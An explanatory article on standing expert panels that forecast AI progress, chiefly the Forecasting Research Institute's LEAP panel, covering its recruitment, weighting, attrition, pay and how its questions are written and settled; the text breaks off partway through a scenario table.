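# Standing expert panels that forecast AI progress and are scored over time

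## What a standing forecasting panel is and why AI got one

A standing forecasting panel is a fixed group of people who repeatedly answer questions about the future over several years, so that researchers can compare each member's answers with what later happens. Economists have had one since 1968. The first one for artificial intelligence began in June 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make and judge predictions, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The people LEAP calls experts are computer scientists, economists, AI industry professionals and AI policy professionals, whom FRI recruits for their knowledge of AI. A group of skilled general forecasters and a sample of the American public also take part. Each round of the survey, called a wave, has its own questions, such as what score AI models will reach on a hard mathematics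 test by 2030, what share of American electricity AI will use, or how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe.

### Forecasts, resolutions and superforecasters

A forecast here is a claim about the future that someone can later check, along with how sure the forecaster is. Forecasters give a probability when asked whether an event will happen, and percentiles when asked about a quantity. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the LEAP project, reports experts' forecasts of the share of US working hours that people will do with help from generative AI in 2030. The median expert's 50th percentile was 18%. The median expert's 25th percentile was 9%, meaning that a typical expert saw a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9%.

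A question is resolved when someone compares the forecasts with what happened, using criteria the organisers wrote before anyone answered. In spring 2026, for example, FRI asked about a measure published by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates how long a software task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and panelists forecast how high it would go by the end of 2026. The median expert answered 3.4 hours. METR's published figure will determine the result, whether or not the panelists agree with it.

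The skilled general forecasters in LEAP are superforecasters. In the early 2010s the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored a long tournament on geopolitical questions. People who finished a year of it in the top 2% for accuracy earned the label "superforecaster". A smaller number earned it later through very accurate forecasts on the public website Good Judgment Open. The psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters stayed accurate from one year to the next, so luck alone does not explain their scores. But they earned the label mostly by forecasting world politics, and nobody has shown that the same skill extends to forecasting how a technology will develop over several decades.

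### What keeping the same people adds

Researchers can also learn what informed people expect of AI from a repeated survey, in which a new sample answers the same questions each time, or from a one-off tournament, in which participants submit one batch of forecasts that are scored as the outcomes become known. Both are cheaper and easier to staff than a panel, but a panel is worth the extra cost for two reasons.

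One advantage of a standing panel is that it shows who changed their mind. In summer 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked LEAP members how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for comparing technologies. Credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8. FRI asked again in April and May 2026, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Surveying a new, perfectly representative sample each time would have found the same rise, but could not have shown how individuals' answers changed. Much larger moves in opposite directions had cancelled out in the average. Some 15% of participants raised their answer by more than a whole level, and 11% lowered theirs by more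 than a whole level.

A standing panel also builds a track record for each member. A tournament scores individuals too, but on answers they all gave in a single season. If AI then advances faster than nearly everyone expected, the entrants who lean towards predicting fast progress will score well on many questions, and the organisers cannot tell whether they read the evidence well or would have predicted fast progress anyway. A panel's members forecast again after the surprise, so those who lean the same way regardless of the evidence will eventually score worse.

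Some projects fall between a tournament and a standing panel. Futurescape's *The tournament* describes a contest on public health, war, the economy and climate change that opened in spring 2022. Its experts, superforecasters and laypeople returned in the springs of 2023 and 2024 to forecast again, one, two and twenty years ahead, and received feedback on their accuracy. Like a panel, the contest followed the same forecasters over time, but it was limited to three rounds.

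Keeping the same panel members has drawbacks. Some drop out, and those who remain may no longer resemble the original group. Members also learn from taking part. LEAP's participants can compare their forecasts with everyone else's once FRI reports a wave, and they will see how their accuracy compares as questions resolve. If a member's forecast then moves towards the panel's median, the cause may be news about AI or only the member's knowledge of the median.

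### The surveys that came before

People have long asked AI researchers when machines will match humans. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counts 19 such surveys, the first published in 1972. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the long-run effects of AI, has run the best-known series, with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. She writes individually to every author she can reach from a set of leading AI conferences and journals, and her invitation does not mention risk, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey. The 2022 round drew 738 responses. The October 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), drew 2,778, or about 15% of those she contacted.

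The headline result of these surveys is the year by which researchers, taken together, see a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gives three estimates, either the probability that such machines will exist after three fixed spans of time or the number of years until the probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The analysts fit a smooth curve through each person's three points, average the curves and find the year when the average crosses 50%. In Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, respondents asked for the years matching fixed probabilities gave timelines 57% shorter than those asked for the probabilities at fixed years.

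By this method the 50% year was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, figures that Zvi quotes in *AI Impacts Survey*. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys, so the thirteen-year shift likely reflects a real change of opinion. But Grace had also widened the invitation list from two publication venues to six, and most of the people who answered in 2023 had not answered in 2022. Analysts can reduce that problem by looking only at authors from the two original venues, but they cannot tell from such data whether any particular researcher's forecast moved, or by how much.

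Another weakness is delay. For the most recent round, Grace surveyed more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish the report until September 2026. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a LEAP member, highlights one of the survey's results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The median researcher expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, the month the report appeared, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, the forecast was off by nearly three decades and was already wrong when readers first saw it. By comparison, FRI released the results of LEAP's first three waves in November 2025, five months after LEAP launched.

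Zhang and colleagues were the first to survey the same people again. In 2019 they wrote to all 352 respondents to the 2016 survey. Eighty-four replied, and after exclusions the team could match 49 of them, about one in seven of the original 352, to their earlier answers. Among these 49, the year by which the forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076.

The team also surveyed a fresh sample of conference authors in 2019, which makes the study an unusually direct comparison of the two designs. The fresh sample put the date at 2060, and the 2016 respondents as a whole had put it at 2058 when the team reanalysed their answers with the same statistics. But the people who answered twice, with the same wording both times, had pushed the date back by fourteen years. The fresh sample had also answered a slightly different question, about machines that do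 more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

The fourteen-year change is weak evidence. With 49 people it was not statistically significant, and the researchers who came back may have differed from those who did not. People with an undergraduate degree from Asia made up 14% of those who replied and 29% of those who did not, and in the fresh sample that group expected human-level machines much sooner than researchers educated in North America. But when the team considered all the demographic variables together, none of them predicted who replied. The study does show that researchers who decide to build a panel three years after the first survey will be unable to get most of the original respondents back.

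None of these efforts produced a record of who had been right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted under human direction, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main gaps. Without resolved forecasts, nobody can check whether events a forecaster calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

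### How LEAP began

FRI designed LEAP to build that record. The plan is to run a new survey every month for at least three years and to repeat earlier questions from the second year on. The surveys have come a little less often than monthly, as the eighth wave opened on April 20, 2026, ten months after the launch. That wave also repeated earlier questions, sooner than planned.

Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, and Craig Falls fund the panel. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,071,000 under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI, which covers two of the three years FRI has promised. A funder with a declared interest in AI risk can't change how a benchmark question resolves, but it could influence which questions are asked.

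Murphy and colleagues justify the project by listing five problems with earlier surveys of AI experts, each with LEAP's remedy:

- The wrong people, or an odd subset of them, may answer. Most earlier surveys drew on authors at machine-learning conferences. FRI also invites economists, industry staff and policy researchers, and weights the replies to match the people on its original invitation lists.
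- Views change, and a one-time survey catches them at one moment. LEAP's members answer for years.
- Vague questions let forecasters with opposite views both claim to have been right. FRI writes the resolution criteria in advance and shows them to everyone who answers.
- Nobody can check a long-range forecast in time to act on it. FRI mixes questions that resolve within months with questions about 2040 and beyond, to see whether the people who do well early hold distinctive views about the long run.
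- Forecasting is tiring, and a flat fee rewards a careless answer as much as a careful one. FRI ties part of the pay to accuracy. In the first three waves the median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster 90.

Only some of these problems call for a panel. Any survey could recruit more widely, write tighter questions or pay for accuracy, and AI Impacts had already addressed nonresponse by offering payments, sending many reminders and checking the demographics of people who did not answer. Because it kept its wording nearly identical from round to round, it also has a longer series of forecasts on the arrival of human-level AI than LEAP will have for years. Questioning the same people over time helps with two problems, which are tracking how views change and judging long-range forecasts that nobody can check.

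The stakes are highest for long-range forecasts. In FRI's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts on AI risk put the odds of an AI catastrophe this century several times higher than superforecasters did. We can't wait until 2100 to learn which group was right, so scores on questions that resolve sooner are among the few pieces of evidence that might favour one group over the other.

Murphy and colleagues call LEAP the first continuous panel survey of AI experts. The claim depends on the word "continuous", because they acknowledge that Zhang and colleagues had already used matched respondents and that AI Impacts ran a similar exercise in 2022.

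### Other projects that look like panels

Three other projects are comparable to LEAP. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress to general readers, runs an annual survey in which anyone can forecast AI test scores, company revenues and public concern about AI at the end of the year. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, asks academics in their field to rate the health of that democracy and forecast political events. The Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has run since 1990, collects predictions of growth, inflation and unemployment from people who forecast the US economy for a living.

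Bright Line Watch has recently added AI to its work as a forecaster rather than a subject. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) gives AI systems' probabilities for political events, with reasoning supplied by the forecasting companies Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch. For six of the events, readers can compare these probabilities with the median expert's forecast.

| Project | Who answers | How often | Same people each time? | Are answers scored? |
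|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP | AI experts, superforecasters and a public sample | About monthly | Yes | Yes, person by person, with pay tied to accuracy |
| AI Digest's survey | Anyone who signs up | Yearly | No, though some people return | Yes, after the year ends |
| Bright Line Watch | Political scientists at US universities | Several times a year | No fixed membership | As a group, when events settle the questions |
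| Survey of Professional Forecasters | Professional economic forecasters | Quarterly | Yes, with gradual turnover | The bank publishes errors for the group, and outsiders can score individuals |

LEAP and the Survey of Professional Forecasters are standing panels, and the other two are repeated surveys. Many of the same professors probably answer successive waves of Bright Line Watch, but the published medians describe whoever replied to each wave. The Philadelphia Fed gives each forecaster an identification number and releases the individual answers without names, which has let economists follow the same anonymous people for decades.

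That panel also has an easier job. Its forecasts of next quarter's unemployment rate resolve within months, and it answers the same question every quarter, so a member who stays five years makes twenty forecasts on one question that can be scored. LEAP's survey waves cover different topics, such as robotics, the economy and security, and many of the questions won't resolve until 2030 or later. Its members will build their track records more slowly, and on questions that differ much more from one another.

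## Choosing panel members and keeping them

A panel's organisers must first decide whose views they want. According to Murphy and colleagues, FRI wanted prominent experts, the people policymakers would be most inclined to consult about AI. An organiser who cared only about accuracy would instead pick members on their past scores, and one who wanted to know what AI researchers think would leave out the economists. FRI's aim leaves out people who know a lot about AI but lack the citations, job title or employer that would bring them to a policymaker's attention.

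The next step is to turn the aim into a list of names, which survey researchers call a sampling frame. People missing from the frame are never invited, so the panel lacks their forecasts even if everyone invited replies.

### Finding the experts

To find computer scientists, FRI used OpenAlex, a public database of research papers. It listed the 200 authors whose AI papers since 2012 had the most citations. Older researchers have had longer to collect citations, so FRI added 100 authors who had first published within the past twelve years, ranked by a citation count that adjusts for the age of each paper. It also listed lead authors whose papers reviewers had rated highly at NeurIPS and ICLR, two leading machine-learning conferences. OpenAlex's broad definition of AI includes papers that apply machine learning to earthquake warnings or solar forecasts, so some of the most cited authors may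 follow the newest language models no more closely than an interested economist does.

FRI found the economists mainly by searching RePEc, a database of economics papers, for authors who write about AI, technological change and growth. Because the search included authors far down the rankings, FRI kept only people with at least 400 citations or a post at a top-50 economics institution. It also listed 60 past and present members of the U.S. Economic Experts Panel, who are prominent economists from all fields.

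Industry staff were harder to find because AI companies rarely publish staff lists. FRI identified 20 companies behind the leading models and looked for the people those companies credit as core contributors. It wanted 220 names and found 209. It then used the business database Crunchbase to look for engineers and researchers at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million. It wanted 550 and found 370, partly because Crunchbase had no contact details for staff at three of the ten best-funded companies.

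To find policy professionals, FRI combined two published lists of think tanks that work on AI and chose up to five researchers at random from each of 62 organisations or programmes. It also listed the people *TIME* magazine named among the 100 most influential in AI in 2023 and 2024, and twelve of them joined the panel.

Too few people accepted, so FRI widened the search to include more company staff, professors from top-ranked computer science departments, people who had attended conferences on the economics of AI, and more researchers from think tanks with low response rates. The table shows the frame before and after this change, with the number of people who completed at least one survey.

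| Group | First list | Full list | Took part | Share of full list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 454 | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economists | 391 | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 561 | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 367 | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| All experts | 1,773 | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

In these counts, FRI groups people by how it found them, but in its results it groups them by the job they hold when they enrol. A well-cited academic who has moved to an AI company therefore counts as industry. By job, the first three waves had 76 computer scientists, 76 industry professionals, 68 economists and 119 policy professionals.

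### Referrals, superforecasters and the public

Some experts joined because another expert recommended them. Referrals can make a panel more uniform, since people tend to recommend colleagues who think as they do. FRI asked each person to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. This produced 172 more invitations. To stay in, a recommended person had to meet the standard for one of the other lists or have more than 1,000 citations (300 for doctoral students and postgraduate researchers). The rule excluded only seven of those who enrolled.

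Superforecasters were much easier to recruit. FRI invited 67 through Good Judgment Inc., the company that maintains the list of them, and 60 (about 90%) took part, compared with 7% of the invited experts. This difference in participation matters when interpreting disagreements between the two groups.

The public sample has about 1,400 members. FRI first invited about 2,600 people who had worked hard on its earlier studies, which lasted several weeks, and then sought out more Republicans over 50 and more people without a college degree. FRI weights members' answers to match the US population on age, gender, race, income, education and party. But people who finish such long forecasting studies are probably more patient and more interested in the future than the general public, and the weights can't correct for that.

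### Whether a 7% response rate is a problem

The 7% figure assumes that FRI invited everyone on the full list. This is reasonable, because Murphy and colleagues call the first list their invite pool and describe the later additions as people they invited. But it may not be exact, because they also write that 36% of invitees came from industry, which matches neither the first list (32%) nor the full one (41%). They also count 339 experts in all, 59 more than in the table, which would raise the rate to about 8%.

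This is low but not alarming compared with similar projects. AI Impacts got answers from about 15% of the researchers it contacted in 2023, but it asked them to complete only one survey, while FRI asks busy people for more than half an hour a month over several years. In 2015, the research organisation NORC recruited about 7,000 households from some 60,000 addresses, or roughly 12%, for AmeriSpeak, its large panel of American households.

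A low response rate does no harm if the people who answer think like the people who don't. For an average forecast, the error from nonresponse is:

error = share who did not answer × (average among those who answered − average among those who did not)

Suppose the experts who answered put the chance of some event at 40% on average, and the others would have said 30%. If 7% answered, the panel's average is 9.3 percentage points higher than the average for the whole frame. If half answered, it is 5 points higher. If both groups would have said 40%, the error is zero at any response rate. A low response rate makes the error larger when the two groups differ, but it isn't evidence that they do.

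Nobody knows what the experts who didn't respond would have forecast, so FRI compared respondents with invitees on traits it could observe. The two groups were similar on many of them. Half the respondents had more than ten years of experience, compared with 56% of invitees. The top-cited computer scientists who responded averaged 120,000 citations, compared with 148,000 for those invited.

Respondents differed greatly from invitees in two ways. Some 28% of respondents, compared with 14% of invitees, had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and effort to where they do the most good. Respondents were also less likely to work at a top AI lab (8%, compared with 18% of invitees).

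Both could matter for forecasts about AI. Many effective altruists worry about catastrophic risks from AI, and the leaders of the top labs predict much faster progress than the typical LEAP expert does. But FRI deliberately defines a tie to effective altruism loosely. It counts anyone who works on AI safety or whose employer has received funding connected to the movement, whatever they think of effective altruism. It also counts people who describe themselves as close to the movement. FRI could more easily learn this about people who joined the panel, which may explain part of the gap.

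### Raking

FRI corrects for such gaps with raking, a common polling method. Raking gives each respondent a weight so that the weighted panel matches the target on several traits at once. The analyst adjusts the weights to match one trait, then the next, and repeats the cycle until all the traits match.

A hypothetical panel of 100 experts has the two gaps FRI found. The target is for 14% of members to have ties to effective altruism and 18% to work at top labs.

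| | People | After matching ties | After matching labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties, top lab | 2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Ties, works elsewhere | 26 | 13.0 | 11.6 |
| No ties, top lab | 6 | 7.2 | 15.8 |
| No ties, works elsewhere | 66 | 78.8 | 70.4 |
| Total with ties | 28 | 14.0 | 13.8 |
| Total at top labs | 8 | 8.2 | 18.0 |

To match the first trait, the analyst multiplies the weights of everyone with ties by 14/28, or 0.5, and everyone else's by 86/72, or 1.19. Lab staff still make up only 8.2% of the weighted panel, so the analyst multiplies their weights by 18/8.2 and the rest by 82/91.8. This corrects the share of lab staff but moves the share with ties slightly off target, to 13.8%. One more round brings both shares within about a hundredth of a percentage point of their targets.

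The correction makes the panel's average less precise. Each of the six lab employees without ties now counts as 2.6 people, so one eccentric answer among them moves the result more than it should. Statisticians measure the loss by dividing the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. The result here is about 80, meaning that the weighted panel of 100 estimates an average about as precisely as an unweighted panel of that size.

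FRI rakes on eight traits: the two above, years of experience, age, gender, continent, education and type of expertise. It takes the targets from the first list, because later additions changed the mix of people. For type of expertise, it instead gives each of the four groups a quarter of the total weight, whatever its share of the list. After raking, 12% of the Wave 1 experts had ties to effective altruism and 16% worked at top labs, which is close to the targets.

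The weights barely changed LEAP's headline results. Murphy and colleagues measured the change in each median in standard deviations, a measure of the spread of the experts' answers. In all three waves the typical change was zero, and the largest changes were a fall of 0.38 and a rise of 0.28. On a question where the standard deviation was 20 percentage points, the largest fall would be almost 8 points, so anyone who relies on a single question should check its unweighted median too. Medians tend to be stable partly because many people answer in round numbers. If a large block of experts says 50%, the weights can shift a good deal before the median changes.

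So the measured gaps probably did not distort the typical forecast much. But FRI adjusts for all eight traits together, and two changes in opposite directions could cancel out. Adjusting separately for effective altruism and lab employment would show whether that happened. Murphy and colleagues also compare experts with superforecasters and the public using unweighted statistical tests, so raking has not corrected those.

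Raking can't correct for differences within a group. In the example, it counts six lab employees as almost 16 people, which assumes, perhaps wrongly, that they think like the colleagues who stayed away. A researcher who expects AI to transform the world within three years might be too busy to fill in surveys, or might be keen to put the prediction on record. Organisers can't tell which from age, employer and education. They could learn more by offering a random group of refusers a higher fee to answer a few questions once, and comparing the answers with the panel's.

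### Pay and effort

FRI pays experts $2,000 for a full year of twelve surveys, or about $167 for each one they complete. Superforecasters get half as much, and members of the public get $8 a survey. FRI also awards prizes for accuracy and for good written explanations.

Experts take a median of 44 minutes, so they earn about $227 an hour. Superforecasters take 90 minutes and earn about $56 an hour. The real rates are lower, since the timer stops whenever someone leaves the survey page, even to look something up. In the first three waves, 47% of superforecasters' explanations ran past 100 words, compared with 25% of experts'. Superforecasters spend more time and write more for half the fee, so the fee is probably not what drives effort. It may do more to keep experts from leaving.

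Experts also make a panel expensive. With as many respondents as Wave 2 had, the flat fees come to about $59,000 a wave, 78% of which goes to experts. Two years of monthly surveys at that size would cost about $1.4 million in fees alone, more than Open Philanthropy's two-year grant of $1,071,000. The panel has another funder and runs surveys slightly less often than monthly, which helps close the gap.

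To catch people who just click through, FRI removes participants who average under 15 minutes per survey and write fewer than ten words per explanation. It requires both because some experts finish early by skipping questions on which they have inside information. The rule removed two experts and 35 members of the public over the first three waves. It catches only the most obvious cases, since anyone who pasted in a paragraph from a chatbot would pass.

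FRI also checked whether the public's forecasts might reflect confusion more than belief. It had earlier accuracy scores for 832 members of the public, from 24 questions about events less than six months away, and it compared the more accurate half with the less accurate half on 68 forecasts about AI. The two groups' answers were statistically indistinguishable in 50% of cases. The more accurate group predicted less progress in 28% and more in 22%. Careless answers don't seem to be pushing the public's forecasts in one direction.

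### Who stays

Murphy and colleagues write that expert completions fell by 23% from Wave 1 to Wave 2 and by 4% from Wave 2 to Wave 3, but these figures probably cover all participants, including the public. Only 339 experts completed at least one of the three waves, and 277 completed the second, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), so expert completions fell by at most 18% from Wave 1 to Wave 2. The paper's dropout rates for each type of expert imply a further fall of 5%.

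| Wave | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (summer 2025) | At most 339 | At most 60 | At most about 1,400 |
| 2 (August–September 2025) | 277 | 58 | 1,022 |
| 3 (autumn 2025) | About 263 | 56 | About 983 |
| 8 (April–May 2026) | At least 211 | 53 | Not published with the results |

The Wave 3 row applies the paper's dropout rates to the Wave 2 counts. The Wave 8 row is also inferred. The Forecasting Research Institute's percentages for superforecasters fit a group of 53, so at least 211 of the 264 people who answered both Wave 1 and Wave 8 were experts. At least 62% of the experts who began were therefore still answering about nine months later. The tenth and latest wave closed on July 7, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its results, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, omits the number of respondents.

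That is respectable retention. Zhang and colleagues got replies from only 24% of the people they recontacted after three years. LEAP has had less time to lose members, but its members are also paid and hear from FRI about once a month.

To offset dropout, NORC recruits about 5,000 new households a year. This keeps AmeriSpeak large, but newcomers have no earlier answers to compare with. The Annenberg Public Policy Center instead recruited about 19% more people than it needed for a panel on American democracy. Of the 2,678 it invited to one wave, 1,617 completed it. It dropped nearly all the rest from future waves, keeping only some new recruits with little schooling. This approach leaves a dependable but even more selected panel.

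Dropout can create a trend even when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose half of a 100-person panel puts the chance of some event at 20% and the other half puts it at 60%. The average is 40%. If 20 people from the lower group leave, the average rises to 45%. Comparing only people who answered both times, as FRI did for Waves 1 and 8, removes this error, but we can't tell from it whether the people who left were the ones changing their minds.

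Track records have a similar problem. Members who see that they have scored poorly may be the most likely to quit. The average score of the remaining members would then improve even if none of them had learned anything. FRI can avoid this by keeping former members in the comparison, since it can still score a 2025 forecast in 2030, after the forecaster has left. It also has to compare people on the same questions, because otherwise a member who left before a wave of hard questions would look better than one who stayed.

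Departures from the panel affect some LEAP questions more than others, because FRI will settle these questions by asking the panelists in 2030. If sceptics keep leaving, the remaining members may be more likely to say that AI progress has been rapid, and forecasters who predicted that answer would then score well partly because of who left.

A judge can test for most of this with data FRI already holds. The simplest test is to compare the Wave 1 forecasts of people who later left with those of people who stayed. If the two sets are similar, dropout has probably done little damage so far. If they differ, the judge can recalculate each trend for the matched group alone and see how much of it remains. Dropout rates by type of expert are less useful with groups this small. Between Waves 2 and 3, the policy group shrank by 7.2% and the economists by 1.7%, but this was a loss of only seven policy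 experts and one economist.

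## Writing questions that can later be settled

Nobody could score forecasts on a question as vague as how fast AI will advance. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, holds that everyone should know, both before and after the event, which outcomes count. This usually requires a narrower question. FRI, for example, asked what share of US working hours people will report doing with help from generative AI, rather than how useful AI will be at work.

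FRI takes ideas for questions from research papers, policy reports, prediction websites, AI leaders' public statements, its academic advisers and the panelists themselves. Each wave has five or six questions. Murphy and colleagues sort the questions by topic.

| Topic | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | What goes into building AI | Private investment in AI worldwide in 2027 and 2030 |
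| Capabilities | What AI systems can do | The best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems |
| Adoption | How much people use AI | The share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars |
| Impacts | Effects on society | The change in the number of US white-collar, blue-collar and service jobs |
| Scenarios | Several outcomes described together | Whether panelists will call AI progress slow, moderate or rapid in 2030 |

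A forecaster can be right about one topic and wrong about another. Someone might correctly predict that AI will drive as well as people do and still overestimate how many driverless taxis cities will allow.

### Formats and dates

FRI asked panelists for the probability that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. It also asked them to forecast the highest score any AI model will have reached on FrontierMath by the first day of 2026, 2028 and 2031. For each of these dates, panelists gave their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, so each entered nine numbers. This takes effort, but the percentiles show how sure each panelist is.

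FRI asks for only a single number for some quantities. In Wave 1, it asked panelists to describe AI's main cognitive limitations in their own words, then grouped the replies into seven categories, including hallucination and a lack of long-term memory. In Wave 2, it asked what percentage of LEAP's experts will agree, at the end of 2030, that each limitation is still serious. A single number is quick to give, but it doesn't show whether a panelist who enters 40% is nearly certain or guessing.

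The dates that questions ask about determine how soon a panel can start scoring. FRI planned to settle 15 of the 18 questions in its first three waves, but only three of the 15 had a date as early as the end of 2025. These were the questions on FrontierMath, on AI-assisted working hours, and on how models that anyone can download compare with those that companies keep private. For the other twelve, the earliest date is the end of 2027 or later. Asking about the same quantity on several dates, as FRI did with FrontierMath, lets organisers score some forecasts early and still collect long-range ones.

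FRI also decides which questions to repeat every year and which to ask only once, for example in response to a new model release. A repeated question needs stable wording, because FRI can't correct an early mistake without losing the comparison with earlier years.

The first Wave 1 question that FRI repeated asked how much AI will affect society by 2040. FRI will never settle it, so the repeated answers can't show who was right. FRI told panelists at the start that the answer was too subjective, and offered ten $200 prizes for thoughtful explanations rather than for accuracy.

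### The figures panelists see first

Before answering, panelists see background information, including a recent value of whatever they are forecasting. Often no official figure exists, so FRI has to estimate one. For example, Waymo was the only US company offering driverless taxis when FRI estimated their share of ride-hailing trips. FRI divided Waymo's roughly 36,000 daily rides by about 13.6 million daily ride-hailing trips and got 0.27%. Without that figure, two panelists who expected the same growth could give very different forecasts because one thought driverless taxis already had 5% of the market and the other thought they had almost none.

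Mistakes in these figures can distort the forecasts. For AI-assisted working hours, FRI showed panelists a baseline of 2.0%, which it described as the average of a range of 1.3% to 5.4% from a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The average of that range is 3.35%, and the 2.0% came from an earlier version of the study. A later version put the range at 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use its midpoint, 4.1%.

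The median expert's forecast of 18% for 2030 was nine times the baseline that panelists saw, but only about four times the revised one. A panelist who expected a ninefold rise would have answered 37% if FRI had shown the revised figure. Others may have pictured a typical office in 2030 and ignored the baseline, so nobody can correct the forecasts by multiplying them all by the same factor. FRI plans to settle the question with the latest edition of the study, so a forecaster could also lose points because the researchers changed how they count hours.

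An error in the question on jobs probably did less harm. FRI listed five blue-collar occupations whose figures for May 2024 add up to about 4,178,000 jobs, but mistakenly gave the white-collar total of 4,530,000. It also showed the correct growth rate, 2.67%, but a panelist who calculated growth from the totals would have got 11%.

Background figures can also lead people to answer a different question. In Wave 3, FRI asked what percentage of weekly lesson time American schoolchildren will spend using AI tutoring or teaching tools. FRI dropped the answers from its analysis because forecasters had read the question in opposite ways.

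The background figures may have contributed. FRI had no figure for lesson time, so it told panelists that 75% of schoolchildren worldwide had used AI at some point, and that 49% of American schoolchildren used ChatGPT for schoolwork at least once a week. A panelist who started from those figures would have been forecasting the share of children who use AI, which is much larger than the share of lesson time. If half of all children used an AI tutor for one hour in a 28-hour school week, the tutor would account for less than 2% of lesson time.

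Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that some questions confuse people even after extensive vetting. Asking a few outsiders to explain this question in their own words would probably have exposed the problem, because its two readings lead to such different answers.

### Who decides the answer

FRI prefers to settle questions with outside data. For FrontierMath, it will use scores from Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test. If Epoch AI changes the problems, FRI will pay for a test on the April 2025 version. If Epoch AI stops reporting scores because models have passed 90%, FRI will consult at least three experts from outside the panel. For models that have seen the problems in training, FRI said only that it may adjust or disqualify their scores.

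Outside data can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. In Wave 2, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked what share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine will be "AI-engaged" in 2030, meaning their abstracts contain at least one term from a list of AI keywords. In its summary of panelists' explanations, FRI reports that many gave low numbers because they expected AI to become too ordinary to mention, like the use of a computer. A low forecast could therefore come from someone who expects few scientists to use AI or someone who expects all of them to. The keyword list also isn't public, so FRI might have to reconstruct it.

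Unclear definitions cause similar trouble. When FRI asked what share of new-drug sales will come from "AI-discovered" drugs, panelists with high forecasts mostly read the term broadly, while those with low forecasts tended to doubt that older statistical tools would count. Part of their disagreement was therefore about what the term meant. FRI plans to have at least five specialists rule on unclear cases, which will produce an answer, but panelists had to forecast without knowing which reading the specialists would choose.

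If no outside figure exists when a question comes due, FRI can ask the panelists for a "nowcast", their best estimate of the current value. For AI-assisted working hours, it will do this only if it can find neither a new edition of the St. Louis study nor a similar one. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the LEAP paper, found with colleagues in 2021 that pooled expert estimates of this kind looked accurate in hindsight. But the panelists would be helping to set the answers used to score their own forecasts. Those who predicted in 2025 that AI would be heavily used may be quicker to conclude in 2030 that it is, and if most panelists share a mistaken impression, FRI will score everyone against it.

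FRI can also reward agreement among panelists, which doesn't require knowing the outcome. In one version, called reciprocal scoring, forecasters predict what another group of forecasters will say. If the other group is trying to be accurate, an accurate forecast should also be a good prediction of theirs. Organisers can therefore score a forecast about 2100 within weeks. But a panelist with unusual knowledge may score better by leaving it out, and forecasters who all make the same error get full marks. FRI did not settle any questions this way in the first three waves, but it plans to try the method.

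Ten of the 18 questions in those waves depend on outside data or outside experts, and two more depend on outside data with a nowcast as a fallback. FRI never intended to settle another three. The panel will settle the remaining three by voting, around the end of 2030, on AI's cognitive limitations, the barriers to its adoption and the overall pace of progress. FRI classes these votes as outside data because the result of a vote is a fact, but the questions are still panel-judged, since panelists' opinions will decide the answers.

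### Slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030

The question on the overall pace of AI progress caused the most trouble. For it, FRI described three scenarios for 2030, each covering research, software, writing, transport and household work.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall role of AI | A capable assistant | An effective collaborator | Matches or surpasses the best people |
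| Research | Good literature reviews, but rarely new solutions to hard problems | Rapid advances alongside human assistants, but no revolutions | Does years of research in months, weeks or days |
| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person eight hours | Almost all of those that take up to five days | No human freelancer does better |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that publishers would release after normal editing | Prize-winning novels |
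| Driverless cars | Cannot go everywhere a human driver can | Can go everywhere a human driver can | Also go off-road, and are 99.9% safer than human drivers |
| Home robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly | Do so in any US home, as fast as most people | Do so anywhere in the world, and fix the plumbing |

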